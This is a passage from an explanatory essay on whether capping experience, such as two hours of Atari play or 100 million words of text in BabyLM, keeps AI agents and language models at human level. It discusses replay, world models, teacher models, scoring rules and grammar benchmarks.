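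Several networks can also share one budget of new play. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) trained five networks together on a shared 100,000 steps and averaged their estimates of how good each action was. This took about eight times the computing time of one network, but under the benchmark's rules it still counted as two hours of play.

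### Practice in a learned simulator

A world model lets an agent practise without touching the game at all. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. The agent plays the real game for a while and saves every step.
2. A network learns from these steps to predict what follows each action, including the next screen, the reward and whether the game ends. This network is the world model.
3. The agent practises inside the world model, which supplies the result of each action while the real game stands still.
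4. The agent goes back to the real game, gets into situations it had not seen before, and adds them to the record.

DIAMOND, one of the systems covered in *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), trains its Atari 100k agent inside a learned model. At a hypothetical ratio of 1,000 simulated steps for every real one, an agent trained this way would turn 1 hour 51 minutes of real play into about 1,850 hours of practice.

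A world model can even train a different agent from the one that gathered its data. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), researchers reproduced several world-model agents, froze each one's final world model and trained a new agent entirely inside it. With DIAMOND, training the new agent took 260 to 280 hours per game on one graphics card, compared with 145 to 150 hours for the original. The new agent took no steps in the real game before its test, but everything it knew about the game came from the first agent's 100,000 real steps.

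Simulated practice helps an agent work out more of what follows from its real play, but it cannot add information about the game that the real play didn't contain. If the agent's world model is inaccurate, it may practise the wrong thing.

People also remember and rehearse, so neither replay nor simulation is inhuman in itself. But human simulation seems much more limited. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) describes it as quick and shallow. The tester's two hours of Atari practice don't include time spent thinking about the games between sessions, so it is consistent not to count the agent's rehearsal either.

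Someone who spent ten hours mulling over two hours of play would multiply the original experience by six, whereas the agents above multiply theirs by hundreds or thousands. A researcher who wants to model human learning should probably count replayed and simulated steps and cap them at a small multiple of real play. The Atari rule already suits someone who wants robots that learn from few real trials, because only the real trials are expensive.

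### Teachers who have read far more

In BabyLM's 2025 interaction track, a second model (the teacher) could help train the model an entrant submitted (the student). The student could read at most 100 million words, including any the teacher wrote for it, and could write at most 100 million of its own. It could not access the teacher's weights, internal activity or probabilities. Entrants could choose one of three Llama models made by Meta, or any model with fewer than a billion parameters, as the teacher, and could train the teacher further without restriction.

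The organisers did not count the teacher's training text, which for the largest permitted teacher was up to about 100,000 times the student's allowance.

Charpentier and colleagues gave an example of how the track could work. The student reads the start of a passage and writes a continuation, and Llama rewrites it to be more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student then trains on the corrected version and learns to prefer it to the original. In the winning entry, Llama instead scored the student's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, and the student learned by reinforcement to earn higher scores. A word limit does not restrict this kind of feedback, because the scores contain no words.

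*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap by limiting the number of scores to 100 million, or 10 million in the smaller track. It also merged the interaction track into the main ones, partly because too few people had entered and no interactive entry had beaten the Strict track's models. If a student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, the teacher's own training text now counts towards the student's limit.

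Oddly, the 2026 rules still let an entrant use Llama to label the nouns and verbs in the training text, but not an ordinary labelling program trained elsewhere, because the text that program learned from would count toward the budget.

The best argument for not counting what a teacher has learned from is that children have teachers too, and nobody counts a mother's reading as part of her child's experience. However, a mother has taken in perhaps several hundred million words, while Llama was trained on trillions, so its corrections may reflect patterns that no parent has had the chance to notice. A teacher that had itself learned from a human-scale budget would be more like a parent, and the rules allow such a teacher but do not require one.

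The organisers also let entrants include machine-written text in the data they assemble. The winning entry in 2024 mixed equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of the mixture was speech to children.

A natural alternative is to have a model write conversations between children and adults. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared conversations GPT-4 had written for children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15 with real ones. The real conversations came from homes, classrooms and talk between adults.

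| | Real conversations | Written by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments without a verb phrase, such as "the red one" | 31–46% of utterances | under 5%, except 30% at age 2 |
| Utterances with at least two predicates | 9–27% | 51–83% |
| Similarity in meaning between one turn and the next, youngest group | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The vocabulary of the synthetic conversations was about right, but the speakers used long, complete sentences, made fewer grammatical errors than real speakers and stuck closely to what the other speaker had just said. Even the conversations for two-year-olds had longer utterances on average than real talk between adults, mainly because the imaginary caregivers talked at such length.

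A model trained on this text would get as many words as a child, but without the interruptions and half-finished sentences that a child has to cope with, which might make learning easier. Bunzeck and Padovani mention earlier work in which models trained on these dialogues did about as well on language tests as models trained on real transcripts, or considerably better, depending on the model's design. Their own study is work in progress and covers one synthetic data set. In a pilot, they made a small model's dialogues more like real speech by training it further on real conversations, so more realistic synthetic speech may be possible.

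### Arriving with earlier experience

A budget that counts only an agent's steps can miss skill that came from another agent. For *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), researchers trained agents on hundreds of millions of frames of Atari. A hundred million frames is about 460 hours of play. Each trained agent then recorded 100,000 steps, or about two hours, and world models learned from those recordings. The researchers chose this setup to study world models, and they describe it openly. Two hours of expert play contain discoveries that a beginner would have to spend much of that time making.

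Language models bring even more to a game, because they have read trillions of words, which may well include advice on how to play it. A budget that counts only game steps would still record zero practice when the model starts. *AtariBench* (2026) tests models that can interpret images on 20 Atari games, and pauses each game while the model decides what to do. In Assault, an enemy shot reaches the player about a fifth of a second after it appears, so the pause removes much of the difficulty for a slow model.

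ARC-AGI-3 gets around this partly by using new games. Each one takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares, and players have to work out both the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public and the organisers hold back another 110, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. To score an agent, they compare its actions with those of people who were playing for the first time. As *VISTA* (2026) sets out, the score for a completed level is

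$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the human baseline. If people took 40 actions, an agent that also takes 40 scores 1, one that takes 80 scores 0.25, and one that takes 400 scores 0.01. An agent that needs only 20 gets 1.15, the maximum. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, and an agent cannot make up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others.

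The baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished. It includes the actions people took to learn how the game worked, so an agent may also explore without losing points. It excludes people who never finished the level, so it is probably a harder standard than a typical newcomer's performance.

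The score counts only actions in the real game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) instructs one agent to build a world model of each game and explains that "Simulation inside the world model is free." The agent could therefore rehearse a level thousands of times between two moves. The score also ignores what players learned beforehand, including an adult's decades of handling objects and a model's training on trillions of words. It is a useful measure of how quickly players with that background learn a new game, but it doesn't measure how much experience they needed in total.

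### A board game and its human baseline

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether models get better at a task by doing it repeatedly. Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. The player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test. A model gets ten playthroughs and may keep notes. The first eight are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two.

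At the launch in July 2026, the human standard was the recollection of one experienced player, who had recently completed 20 objectives. Epoch AI then ran a proper comparison that summer. It recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks and paid them 30 dollars an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The volunteers had the same information as the models, used a similar text interface, and were strongly encouraged not to look for help online. They also had ten playthroughs, but could stop learning early by announcing that their next two playthroughs would be scored. The results exclude two people who dropped out early.

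This equalises practice during the experiment better than most comparisons do, but it doesn't equalise earlier experience. Some volunteers already knew the game, so the human average is not an average for beginners. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, found a card that let it avoid many of the game's difficulties, as the best human player had, and Epoch AI then banned the card from later tests of models. The volunteers had been allowed to use it, so the comparison now somewhat disadvantages the models. Even so, Epoch AI reports that the best models now average above the median person.

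Epoch AI's most useful idea is a second test that separates what a model can already do from what it learns by playing. The model gets only two playthroughs and is told to score as high as it can straight away. Epoch AI then subtracts that score from the model's score after ten playthroughs. In July the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. People can't forget the game and start again, so for them the researchers subtract the score on the first two playthroughs from the score on the last two.

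### Advantages that remain under any data cap

Developers try many designs before publishing one, and each trial uses experience that no budget includes. Schwarzer and colleagues removed parts of BBF one at a time to find out which mattered, and ran each version 15 times on all 26 Atari 100k games. Testing one version that way takes about 720 hours of play, although each agent plays for only about two. Tuning alone can produce large gains. Schwarzer and colleagues mention two earlier agents that beat the existing methods on Atari 100k just by changing the settings of known algorithms.

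Choices made this way might work only on the 26 test games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 other Atari games and found that most of its components helped even more there, so the gains did not come only from fitting the benchmark. BabyLM doesn't limit tuning either, and its organisers admit that groups with more money can afford more of it.

People also benefit from a long process of trial and error, since evolution shaped the brain they learn with. If a child's budget leaves out evolution, there is a case for leaving tuning out of a machine's. But tuning can target the test more directly, because a developer can keep whichever settings score highest at Frostbite, a game evolution never selected people to play.

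Copying is a bigger problem for a cap that applies to each agent separately. Suppose 1,000 agents play for 111 minutes each and their developers combine what they learned into one network. That network draws on 1,850 hours of play, although no agent exceeded its limit. People can share what they know by talking and writing, but each person still has to learn a skill for themselves. A cap on experience would therefore have to cover everything that shaped a network, including the experience of other networks that its developers copied or merged into it.

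Finally, machines don't get tired. Epoch AI let its volunteers finish early because ten playthroughs are a lot to ask of someone with a job and a family. A model can play all ten in a row without getting bored or losing concentration. A person and a model with equal hours may therefore get quite different amounts of useful practice, and giving both fewer hours wouldn't make the person less tired at the end of a long session.

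## Whether a cap keeps trained agents at human level

Since 2019, the Atari 100k benchmark has limited agents to the same two hours with each game, so it shows how ability changes under a fixed cap. The first agent's median score was about a seventh of the human tester's. The best agents now roughly match the tester on average, but only because the games they play far better than the tester offset those they play far worse.

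### From SimPLe to EfficientZero

The benchmark began with SimPLe, an agent that learned a world model and practised inside it. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), SimPLe collected 102,400 real steps, or 114 minutes of play, in 16 rounds of 6,400. It also took about 15 million simulated steps, nearly 150 for each real one. Its median human-normalised score was 0.144, where 1 is the tester's level.

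Other researchers soon showed that this result didn't require a world model. They changed the settings of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, to suit a small budget. Their version, DER, had a median of 0.189.

The biggest jump came from EfficientZero. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, report a mean of 194.3% of the tester's score and a median of 109.0%, though a later section gives 190.4% and 116.0%. DQN had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% after 500 times as much play.

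EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind agent that looks ahead before it acts:

1. A network turns the screen into an abstract state, which is a list of numbers.
2. A learned model predicts the next state and the reward for each action the agent considers.
3. The agent repeats this to build a tree of possible futures. It looks mostly at actions that seem good and at actions it has rarely examined.
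4. The network trains to choose as the search chose, so the next search starts from better guesses.

With only two hours of data, MuZero's learned model is poor and the search goes wrong. Ye and colleagues made three changes to fix this.

EfficientZero gives its model more to learn from than MuZero does. MuZero's model learns only from rewards, estimates of future reward and the actions its search rated best. In many games the reward is nearly always zero, so the model learns little from each step. EfficientZero also trains the model's predicted next state to match the state it computes from the actual next screen, so the model has at least a few hundred numbers to predict at every step.

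EfficientZero also changed the model to predict the total reward over the next several steps instead of exactly when a reward will arrive. In Pong, it is easy to see that a paddle that stays still will miss the ball, but hard to tell on which step the point will be lost. If the model predicts the loss on the fourth step and it comes on the fifth, the model is wrong about both steps, but the total is −1 in either case.

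The last change deals with old records. Suppose an early version of the agent made a good move and then missed an easy ball. The stored rewards make the good move look bad, although the current agent would have hit the ball. EfficientZero therefore uses the recorded rewards for the first few steps, then estimates the rest with its current model.

None of these changes gives the agent any more play. They let it learn more from the screens and rewards it already has.

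### How BBF does it without looking ahead

BBF, from 2023, reached a similar level without search. It estimates how much reward each action will lead to and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Schwarzer and colleagues put its training time at about six hours on one graphics card, at most a quarter of EfficientZero's. They built BBF from SR-SPR, an earlier agent that already combined heavy replay with periodic resets, and roughly doubled SR-SPR's score.

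*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks BBF's larger network as the most important of its techniques, followed by its high replay ratio and its resets. The network has 15 layers, each four times the standard width, whereas DQN's successors usually had three convolutional layers. Size alone doesn't help much. SR-SPR did best at one to two times the standard width, and when Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF's layers another five times wider, its score fell, probably because so large a network can fit two hours of play too closely. BBF guards against this with resets and weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights slightly at each update.

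BBF also changes two other settings as it trains. The first is the number of future rewards it counts directly before relying on an estimate for the rest. This number starts at ten steps after each reset and falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. With a larger number, BBF learns more quickly which actions led to a reward, but its estimates end up with larger errors.

The other setting is the discount factor $\gamma$, which gives a reward $t$ steps away a weight of $\gamma^t$. BBF raises it from 0.97 to 0.997. For a reward 100 steps away, or about seven seconds of play, the weight is

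$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05 \qquad\qquad 0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$$

BBF first learns to collect rewards that come soon and later learns to plan for more distant ones. It also trains its network to predict its own encoding of future screens, much like EfficientZero's first change.

### The best scores since 2023

Researchers use three averages to summarise results on the 26 games. The mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle score. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the results of every training run on every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

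| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | – | 0.144 | – |
| DER | 2019 | 0.350 | 0.189 | 0.183 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.943 | 1.090 | – |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 1.566 | – | – |
| EASimulus | 2026 | 1.818 | 0.773 | 1.004 |
| Chen and colleagues' agent | 2026 | 1.799 | 1.045 | 1.070 |

Several recent gains come from directing the agent's attention. *DyMoDreamer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares each frame with the previous one and gives the agent a second image that shows only the parts that changed and their surroundings. This helps with objects like the ball in Pong, which is tiny but decides every point. The idea came partly from infants, who attend to moving objects. *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to predict which parts of the screen will change.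 Adding this to an existing agent, Simulus, raised its mean score from 1.609 to 1.818. Both methods build in a preference for change that people may share, and both help the agent learn more from the same amount of play.

The highest IQM in the table, 1.070, comes from an agent in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They noticed that when an action earns a reward, the network also rates that action highly on the next screen, because the two screens look alike. The next update then assumes that the agent will repeat the action, which raises the first estimate further. To prevent this, their agent cannot assume a repeat immediately after a reward. It also averages several networks and resets any layer in which a few weights have grown much larger than the rest.

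This is a weak claim to a record. Chen and colleagues reported the score themselves, it beats BBF's published IQM by only 0.025, and BBF has the higher mean. Their comparison also omits EfficientZero, whose median and mean from 2021 are both higher than their agent's. Peng and colleagues likewise exclude agents that search ahead. Which agent is best therefore depends on which average is used and whether searching ahead is allowed.

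Published scores can also change when someone else runs the agent. Feigenbaum and colleagues got an IQM of 0.84 for BBF, well below the published 1.045, probably mainly because they used a replay ratio of 2 to save computing time, while Schwarzer and colleagues used 8. With batches of 32, this means the agent trained on each step about 64 times instead of 256. Their average is also less certain because they trained the agent five times per game, compared with 50 for the published result.

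Their reference scores for random play and for the tester also differ slightly from those Peng and colleagues use. In the game Krull, BBF's 7,952.5 points come to 5.71 with their reference scores and 5.95 with Peng and colleagues'. Differences like this affect the mean more than the IQM, which usually drops scores this high.

At the same replay ratio of 2, Feigenbaum and colleagues' own agent, MeanQ-BBF, reached an IQM of 0.96 in the version that trains five networks together. A single BBF network widened to about the same total size scored only 0.72, even though it took 14 times as much computing time as ordinary BBF. Extra computation can therefore raise a capped agent's ability, but only with the right design. MeanQ-BBF might do better still at a replay ratio of 8, which the researchers didn't try.

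*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an IQM of 0.42, well below the tester's score, for an agent designed to be small, fast and useful for many kinds of task. Agents published that year under the same cap range from 0.42 to 1.07.

### What an average of 1 hides

DreamerV3, a widely used agent that practises in a world model, shows how much scores can vary between games. Its published scores are 82 in Boxing and 97 in Amidar, a maze game. Random play earns 0.1 and 5.8 in these games, and the tester earned 12.1 and 1,719.5. The human-normalised scores are

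$$\text{Boxing: } \frac{82 - 0.1}{12.1 - 0.1} \approx 6.83 \qquad\qquad \text{Amidar: } \frac{97 - 5.8}{1719.5 - 5.8} \approx 0.05$$

DreamerV3 reaches 683% of the tester's score in one game and 5% in the other, so its average of 344% is far from its result in either game.

Liu and colleagues give DreamerV3 a mean score of 1.25, a median of 0.49 and an IQM of 0.54 over all 26 games. The agent appears to play 25% better than the tester by the mean, but only about half as well by the median. Boxing alone accounts for 0.26 of the mean, and the mean of the other 25 games is about 1.03.

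The IQM is less sensitive to such extremes, but an IQM of 1 can still be misleading. EASimulus has an IQM of 1.004, almost exactly the tester's level. These are some of its scores:

| Game | EASimulus | Tester | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 236.5 | 30.5 | 8.15 |
| Boxing | 87.4 | 12.1 | 7.28 |
| Krull | 9,065 | 2,666 | 6.99 |
| Pong | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.15 |
| Kung Fu Master | 19,456 | 22,736 | 0.85 |
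| Frostbite | 580 | 4,335 | 0.12 |
| Seaquest | 1,406 | 42,055 | 0.03 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 69,571 | 0.001 |

EASimulus scores more than twice the tester's level in ten of the 26 games, less than half of it in twelve, and in between in only four. The median, 0.77, is halfway between the scores in Bank Heist (0.69) and Kung Fu Master (0.85). If we drop the six highest and six lowest game averages, the remaining 14 have a mean of 1.09, close to the official IQM, which Peng and colleagues calculate from separate runs. But these 14 averages still range from 0.17 to 2.65.

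A person with this profile is hard to imagine. Someone might well beat the tester at Breakout by a wide margin, but the same person would also have to score about a thousandth of what the tester did on Private Eye after two hours of play. Scores from many people on all 26 games would show whether anyone has this profile, but the benchmark relies on one reference score per game.

In Breakout and Boxing, the player scores often and benefits from precise timing, so an agent quickly learns which actions earn points. Private Eye, by contrast, requires exploring many scenes. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, some agents collect only the small reward in the first scene and get no further. The paper also describes Freeway as difficult. The player gets no reward until a chicken has crossed a road, and some agents never complete a crossing.

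The choice of games also favours machines. The SimPLe paper chose these 26 because existing learning algorithms could already solve them, given enough play. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the games don't require advanced exploration or memory, though Private Eye is a partial exception. A random selection of Atari games would probably include more that agents play badly.

Results also vary between runs of the same agent. In Kangaroo, MeanQ-BBF averaged 2,497 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3,205, while the tester scored 3,035. Some runs must therefore have beaten the tester while others failed badly, though all had the same design and two hours of play. A developer could train many copies, each within the cap, and keep the best.

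### The person behind the score

A normalised score of 1 usually represents the performance of a single professional games tester, though Feigenbaum and colleagues describe it as average human performance. In DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the tester played with the sound off and could not pause the game or reload an earlier position. The tester's score was the average of about 20 attempts, each lasting at most five minutes.

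An agent whose test games can last longer than five minutes has an advantage in any game where a good player can keep collecting points. The reference scores have changed since the 2015 paper, which gives the tester 4.3 points in Boxing. Current tables give 12.1. With the older figure, DreamerV3's score of 82 would count as 1,950% of the tester's instead of 683%.

People can also keep improving after two hours of practice, so the tester's score doesn't show what the same person would achieve after 20 hours. After watching an expert, two of the researchers in the Frostbite study matched that score within 20 minutes, so it isn't a firm measure of what people can do in two hours either.

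An agent that scores above 1 in a game has therefore beaten a fairly new player. That is a sensible reference for comparing how much agents and people learn from two hours of play, but a poor one for judging whether a cap keeps machines below the best human performance, because an agent far above that player could be either below or above an expert.

### What the cap still prevents

The cap does hold back any particular agent. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives scores for DreamerV3 after 2.5 million steps, or about 46 hours of play. The table compares them with the two-hour scores that Peng and colleagues report, using the first six of the 26 games alphabetically.

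| Game | After 2 hours | After 46 hours | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,025 | 4,838 | 7,128 |
| Amidar | 131 | 470 | 1,720 |
| Assault | 724 | 3,518 | 742 |
| Asterix | 1,024 | 7,319 | 8,503 |
| Bank Heist | 1,019 | 801 | 753 |
| Battle Zone | 11,247 | 22,599 | 37,188 |

With 25 times as much practice, DreamerV3 scored at least twice as high in five of the six games. In Assault, its score rose from just below the tester's to almost five times the tester's. Its score in Bank Heist fell, which may be because the two sets of scores come from different versions of the program and different test conditions. These differences make the comparison rough, but the overall difference in scores is too large for them alone to explain.

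A better method can make up for much less practice. DQN had a mean of 0.25 in the 46-hour tests, while BBF had a mean of 2.25 after two hours. The DQN figure covers more games than the 26 in Atari 100k, and the additional ones may be harder, so BBF's true advantage is probably smaller than the gap between these means. Still, it is impossible to tell from two hours of practice alone whether an agent will be hopeless at a game or several times better than the tester.

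### Getting more from a fixed amount of text

Language models can also do better on the same data when developers use more computation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get with limited text and unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens. At the ratio of tokens to words that Houghton and colleagues found for BabyLM, that is about 130 million words, slightly more than the competition's larger limit.

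The usual approach is to use a bigger model and train on the text more times. This helped at first, but eventually the models overfitted the text. Kim and colleagues found that using about 30 times the usual weight decay let bigger models keep improving. Training several models separately and combining their predictions improved the results further.

They estimate that with enough computation these methods would match what their baseline could achieve with 5.17 times as much text. For a cap of 200 million tokens, that is like raising the limit to about a billion. The estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the models they trained, so it is less certain than a direct result. They also trained a single model to copy a combined group of models eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining them. A developer could therefore do the computation-heavy training once and end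 up with a fairly small model.

Weight decay and combined networks also helped game agents learn more from two hours of play. Both methods reduce overfitting, the main danger when a large network is trained repeatedly on a small amount of data. This makes it more likely that the gains on Atari reflect something general about learning from limited data rather than tricks specific to old video games.

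A cap's rules can block some of these gains. For example, BabyLM's limit on total exposure rules out very heavy repetition, but a limit that counts only distinct words would allow any amount of it.

### How much tighter the cap would have to be

A cap would need to tighten over time to keep agents at the same level. Schwarzer and colleagues compared how many steps agents need to reach an IQM of 1. BBF needs about 100,000, a fifth as many as SR-SPR and no more than a sixteenth as many as DQN or Rainbow. In 2018, a cap of about 30 hours per game would have kept Rainbow at or below the tester's level by this measure. By 2023, BBF could reach that level in under two hours. To keep agents at or below that level throughout, the cap would have had to halve about every 15 months.

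That rate depends on which agents we compare, and it may not continue. On Atari 100k the best published IQM has barely risen since 2023, from 1.045 to 1.070, perhaps because the easiest improvements have already been made. Some games also have a maximum score. In Pong, for example, a perfect 21 is only 1.18 on the normalised scale. But agents still score far below the tester in about half of the games, so a method that made them better at exploring could raise the average considerably without any more play. Schwarzer and colleagues call for harder goals because matching the tester on average no longer separates the best agents.

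Lowering the cap whenever a better method appeared would require testing each new method to see how much practice it needs. The cap would always be based on methods already found, so an agent trained with a newer method could be well above the intended level.

Even a cap updated for new methods would not produce an agent with human-level ability across all 26 games. The cap would have to be much lower than two hours of practice to keep EASimulus at the tester's level in Breakout. With so little practice, EASimulus would probably do even worse in Seaquest, where it reaches only 3% of the tester's score after two hours.

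## What language models learn from a child's amount of text

Language models trained on a child's amount of text perform almost as unevenly as the Atari agents. The best models trained on 100 million words score within a few points of people on a broad test of English grammar. Other models, trained on up to 50 million words, do little better than guessing when tested on questions that most children can form by the age of five. Models trained on speech recorded in family homes learn almost nothing about the world that the speech describes.

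### Grammar scores close to people's

Most of the evidence on grammar comes from minimal pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in a single feature, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP, the usual collection for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering twelve areas of grammar. The BabyLM organisers also use language-understanding tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

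*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 competition. It compares the 162 models submitted by 31 participants with two models trained on far more text, Llama 2 70B and RoBERTa (an improved version of BERT). The last column of the table gives results on the sorting test that Warstadt and Bowman described, where the training examples fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. A score of 1 means a model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

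| Model | Training text | BLiMP | Language understanding | Rule it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 84% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | about 30 billion tokens | 87% | 79% | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 85% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 70% | 0.13 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 63% | 62% | 0.10 |

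The best entry on BLiMP was about three points short of the human score. ELC-BERT slightly outscored Llama 2, which had trained on over 10,000 times as much text. When trained on only 10 million words, it also beat the baseline trained on 100 million, so on this test its better design more than made up for having a tenth of the data.

The language-understanding scores overstate the capped models' ability relative to Llama 2, because the capped models were trained further on examples of each task, while Llama 2 was only given examples in its prompt. Without the extra training, the organisers' baselines did no better than chance. In 2025 the organisers revisited prompting and concluded that 100 million words was too little training text for it to work. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion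 tokens. A person who has heard 100 million words can listen to an explanation of a new task and try it. In the 2025 results, some models trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but all of them scored below both Llama and people on language understanding.

ELC-BERT's result in the last column seems to come from its design rather than from human-sized training. It followed the grammatical rule more often than models trained on vastly more text, but it did so more often with 100 million words than with 10 million. The figures are also in doubt, because Bazin and colleagues, in their retrospective of September 2026, give ELC-BERT scores of only 0.10 and −0.01 for the two amounts of text. They say that most of the 2023 entries leaned towards the superficial rule. The organisers dropped the test in later years.

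### Winning designs and the failure of easy-to-hard ordering

The winning entries mostly changed the network or its training task. Each layer of ELC-BERT receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, whereas a layer in an ordinary network receives mainly the output of the layer just before it. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, trains one network both to fill in a hidden word from the words on either side and to predict the next word from those before it. It scored 86% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words.

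In 2025 the Strict track's winner on language tasks was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text with varying amounts hidden. The Strict-Small winner was trained by hiding the words that the model predicted least accurately. The organisers also retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit on repetition. Its best version in the Strict track beat the winner on the language tasks, averaging 63.0 against 58.4. In Strict-Small, the best GPT-BERT scored slightly below the winner, with 57.3 against 58.3.

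Models that fill in hidden words do better on BLiMP than models that only predict the next word. GPT-2, a next-word model, scored 75% with 100 million words, less than ELC-BERT with 10 million. But models that fill in hidden words can use words that come later in the sentence, which a listener has not yet heard, so their high scores are weaker evidence about people. Bazin and colleagues add that people also learn to produce sentences, which next-word models can do but models that only fill in blanks cannot. This objection applies less to GPT-BERT, which can both fill in blanks and predict the next word.

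Many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which presents the training text in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. The language that children hear also becomes more complex as they grow. Entrants have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure. Warstadt and colleagues call the 2023 attempts "largely unsuccessful", including a systematic comparison of several strategies that found few improvements. Curriculum learning was still the most popular approach in 2025, but orderings designed by people again gave no consistent benefit.

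Using the model to select examples worked better. Some entrants prioritized examples that most affected the model's predictions, or those for which its predictions were least certain. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to grouping examples with similar effects or similar uncertainty, rather than to ordering them from easy to hard. One partial exception comes from work with simplified text, where models with fewer than 200 million parameters benefited from moving from simple to complex text, while larger ones did better on a mixture.

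When the order of a child's language input makes no difference to what a network learns from it, the reason could be that the network learns differently from a child. It could also be that sentence length is a poor guide to what a child finds hard, because a short remark may depend on something in the room that the transcript leaves out.

### Word order or sentence structure?

English questions are a better test of how a model generalises, because nearly all the questions a child hears fit both the linear and the structural rule from the barking-dog example. The two rules produce different questions only when the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "has" or "did") is outside the main clause. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) tested which rule networks learn from speech addressed to children.

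Yedetore and colleagues took transcripts of North American conversations with children, left out what the children said, and trained networks on about 8.5 million words to predict the next word. Some were transformers, the usual design for language models, and the others were LSTMs, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. Neither design has a built-in preference for sentence structure. The researchers trained ten copies of each and checked that they had learned the speech reasonably well. Both designs beat a standard model based on counts of five-word sequences, and most copies scored above 90% on simpler minimal pairs.

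The main test began with statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try." Yedetore and colleagues made six candidate questions from each statement by putting either auxiliary at the front and then deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. The networks most often gave the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which put the first auxiliary at the front but delete the main one. They chose the correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", second least often.

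Only two of the six candidates followed sentence structure throughout. One was the correct question, and the other repeated "did", as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" The LSTMs chose one of these two 26% of the time and the transformers 27%, compared with 33% for random choice.

Because the rules describe how a statement relates to a question, Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 real examples. On ordinary new examples, the networks got the first word of the question right almost every time. When the first auxiliary was not the main one, they followed the linear rule more often than the structural one. Many choices depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained. With some pairs, a network usually began the question with the same auxiliary wherever it stood in the statement, and with others it usually began with a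 word that was neither. Training first on the full transcripts made the LSTMs somewhat more likely to follow the structural rule and the transformers less likely.

Children make different mistakes from the networks. Yedetore and colleagues compare their networks with children aged three to five in a 1987 study by Crain and Nakayama. The children made many errors, but mostly of the "did … did" kind, which respects sentence structure. Errors that follow the linear rule are very rare in children. The networks therefore fell short of human-like behavior in the kind of error they made as well as in their score.

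In other studies, models trained on large amounts of internet text have done well on questions. Those studies used different designs and tests, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the better results. But if it is the main reason, capping the text makes models less like people in this case. We would expect this from the example with Bayes' rule, because a learner that sees few informative sentences falls back on its starting assumptions.

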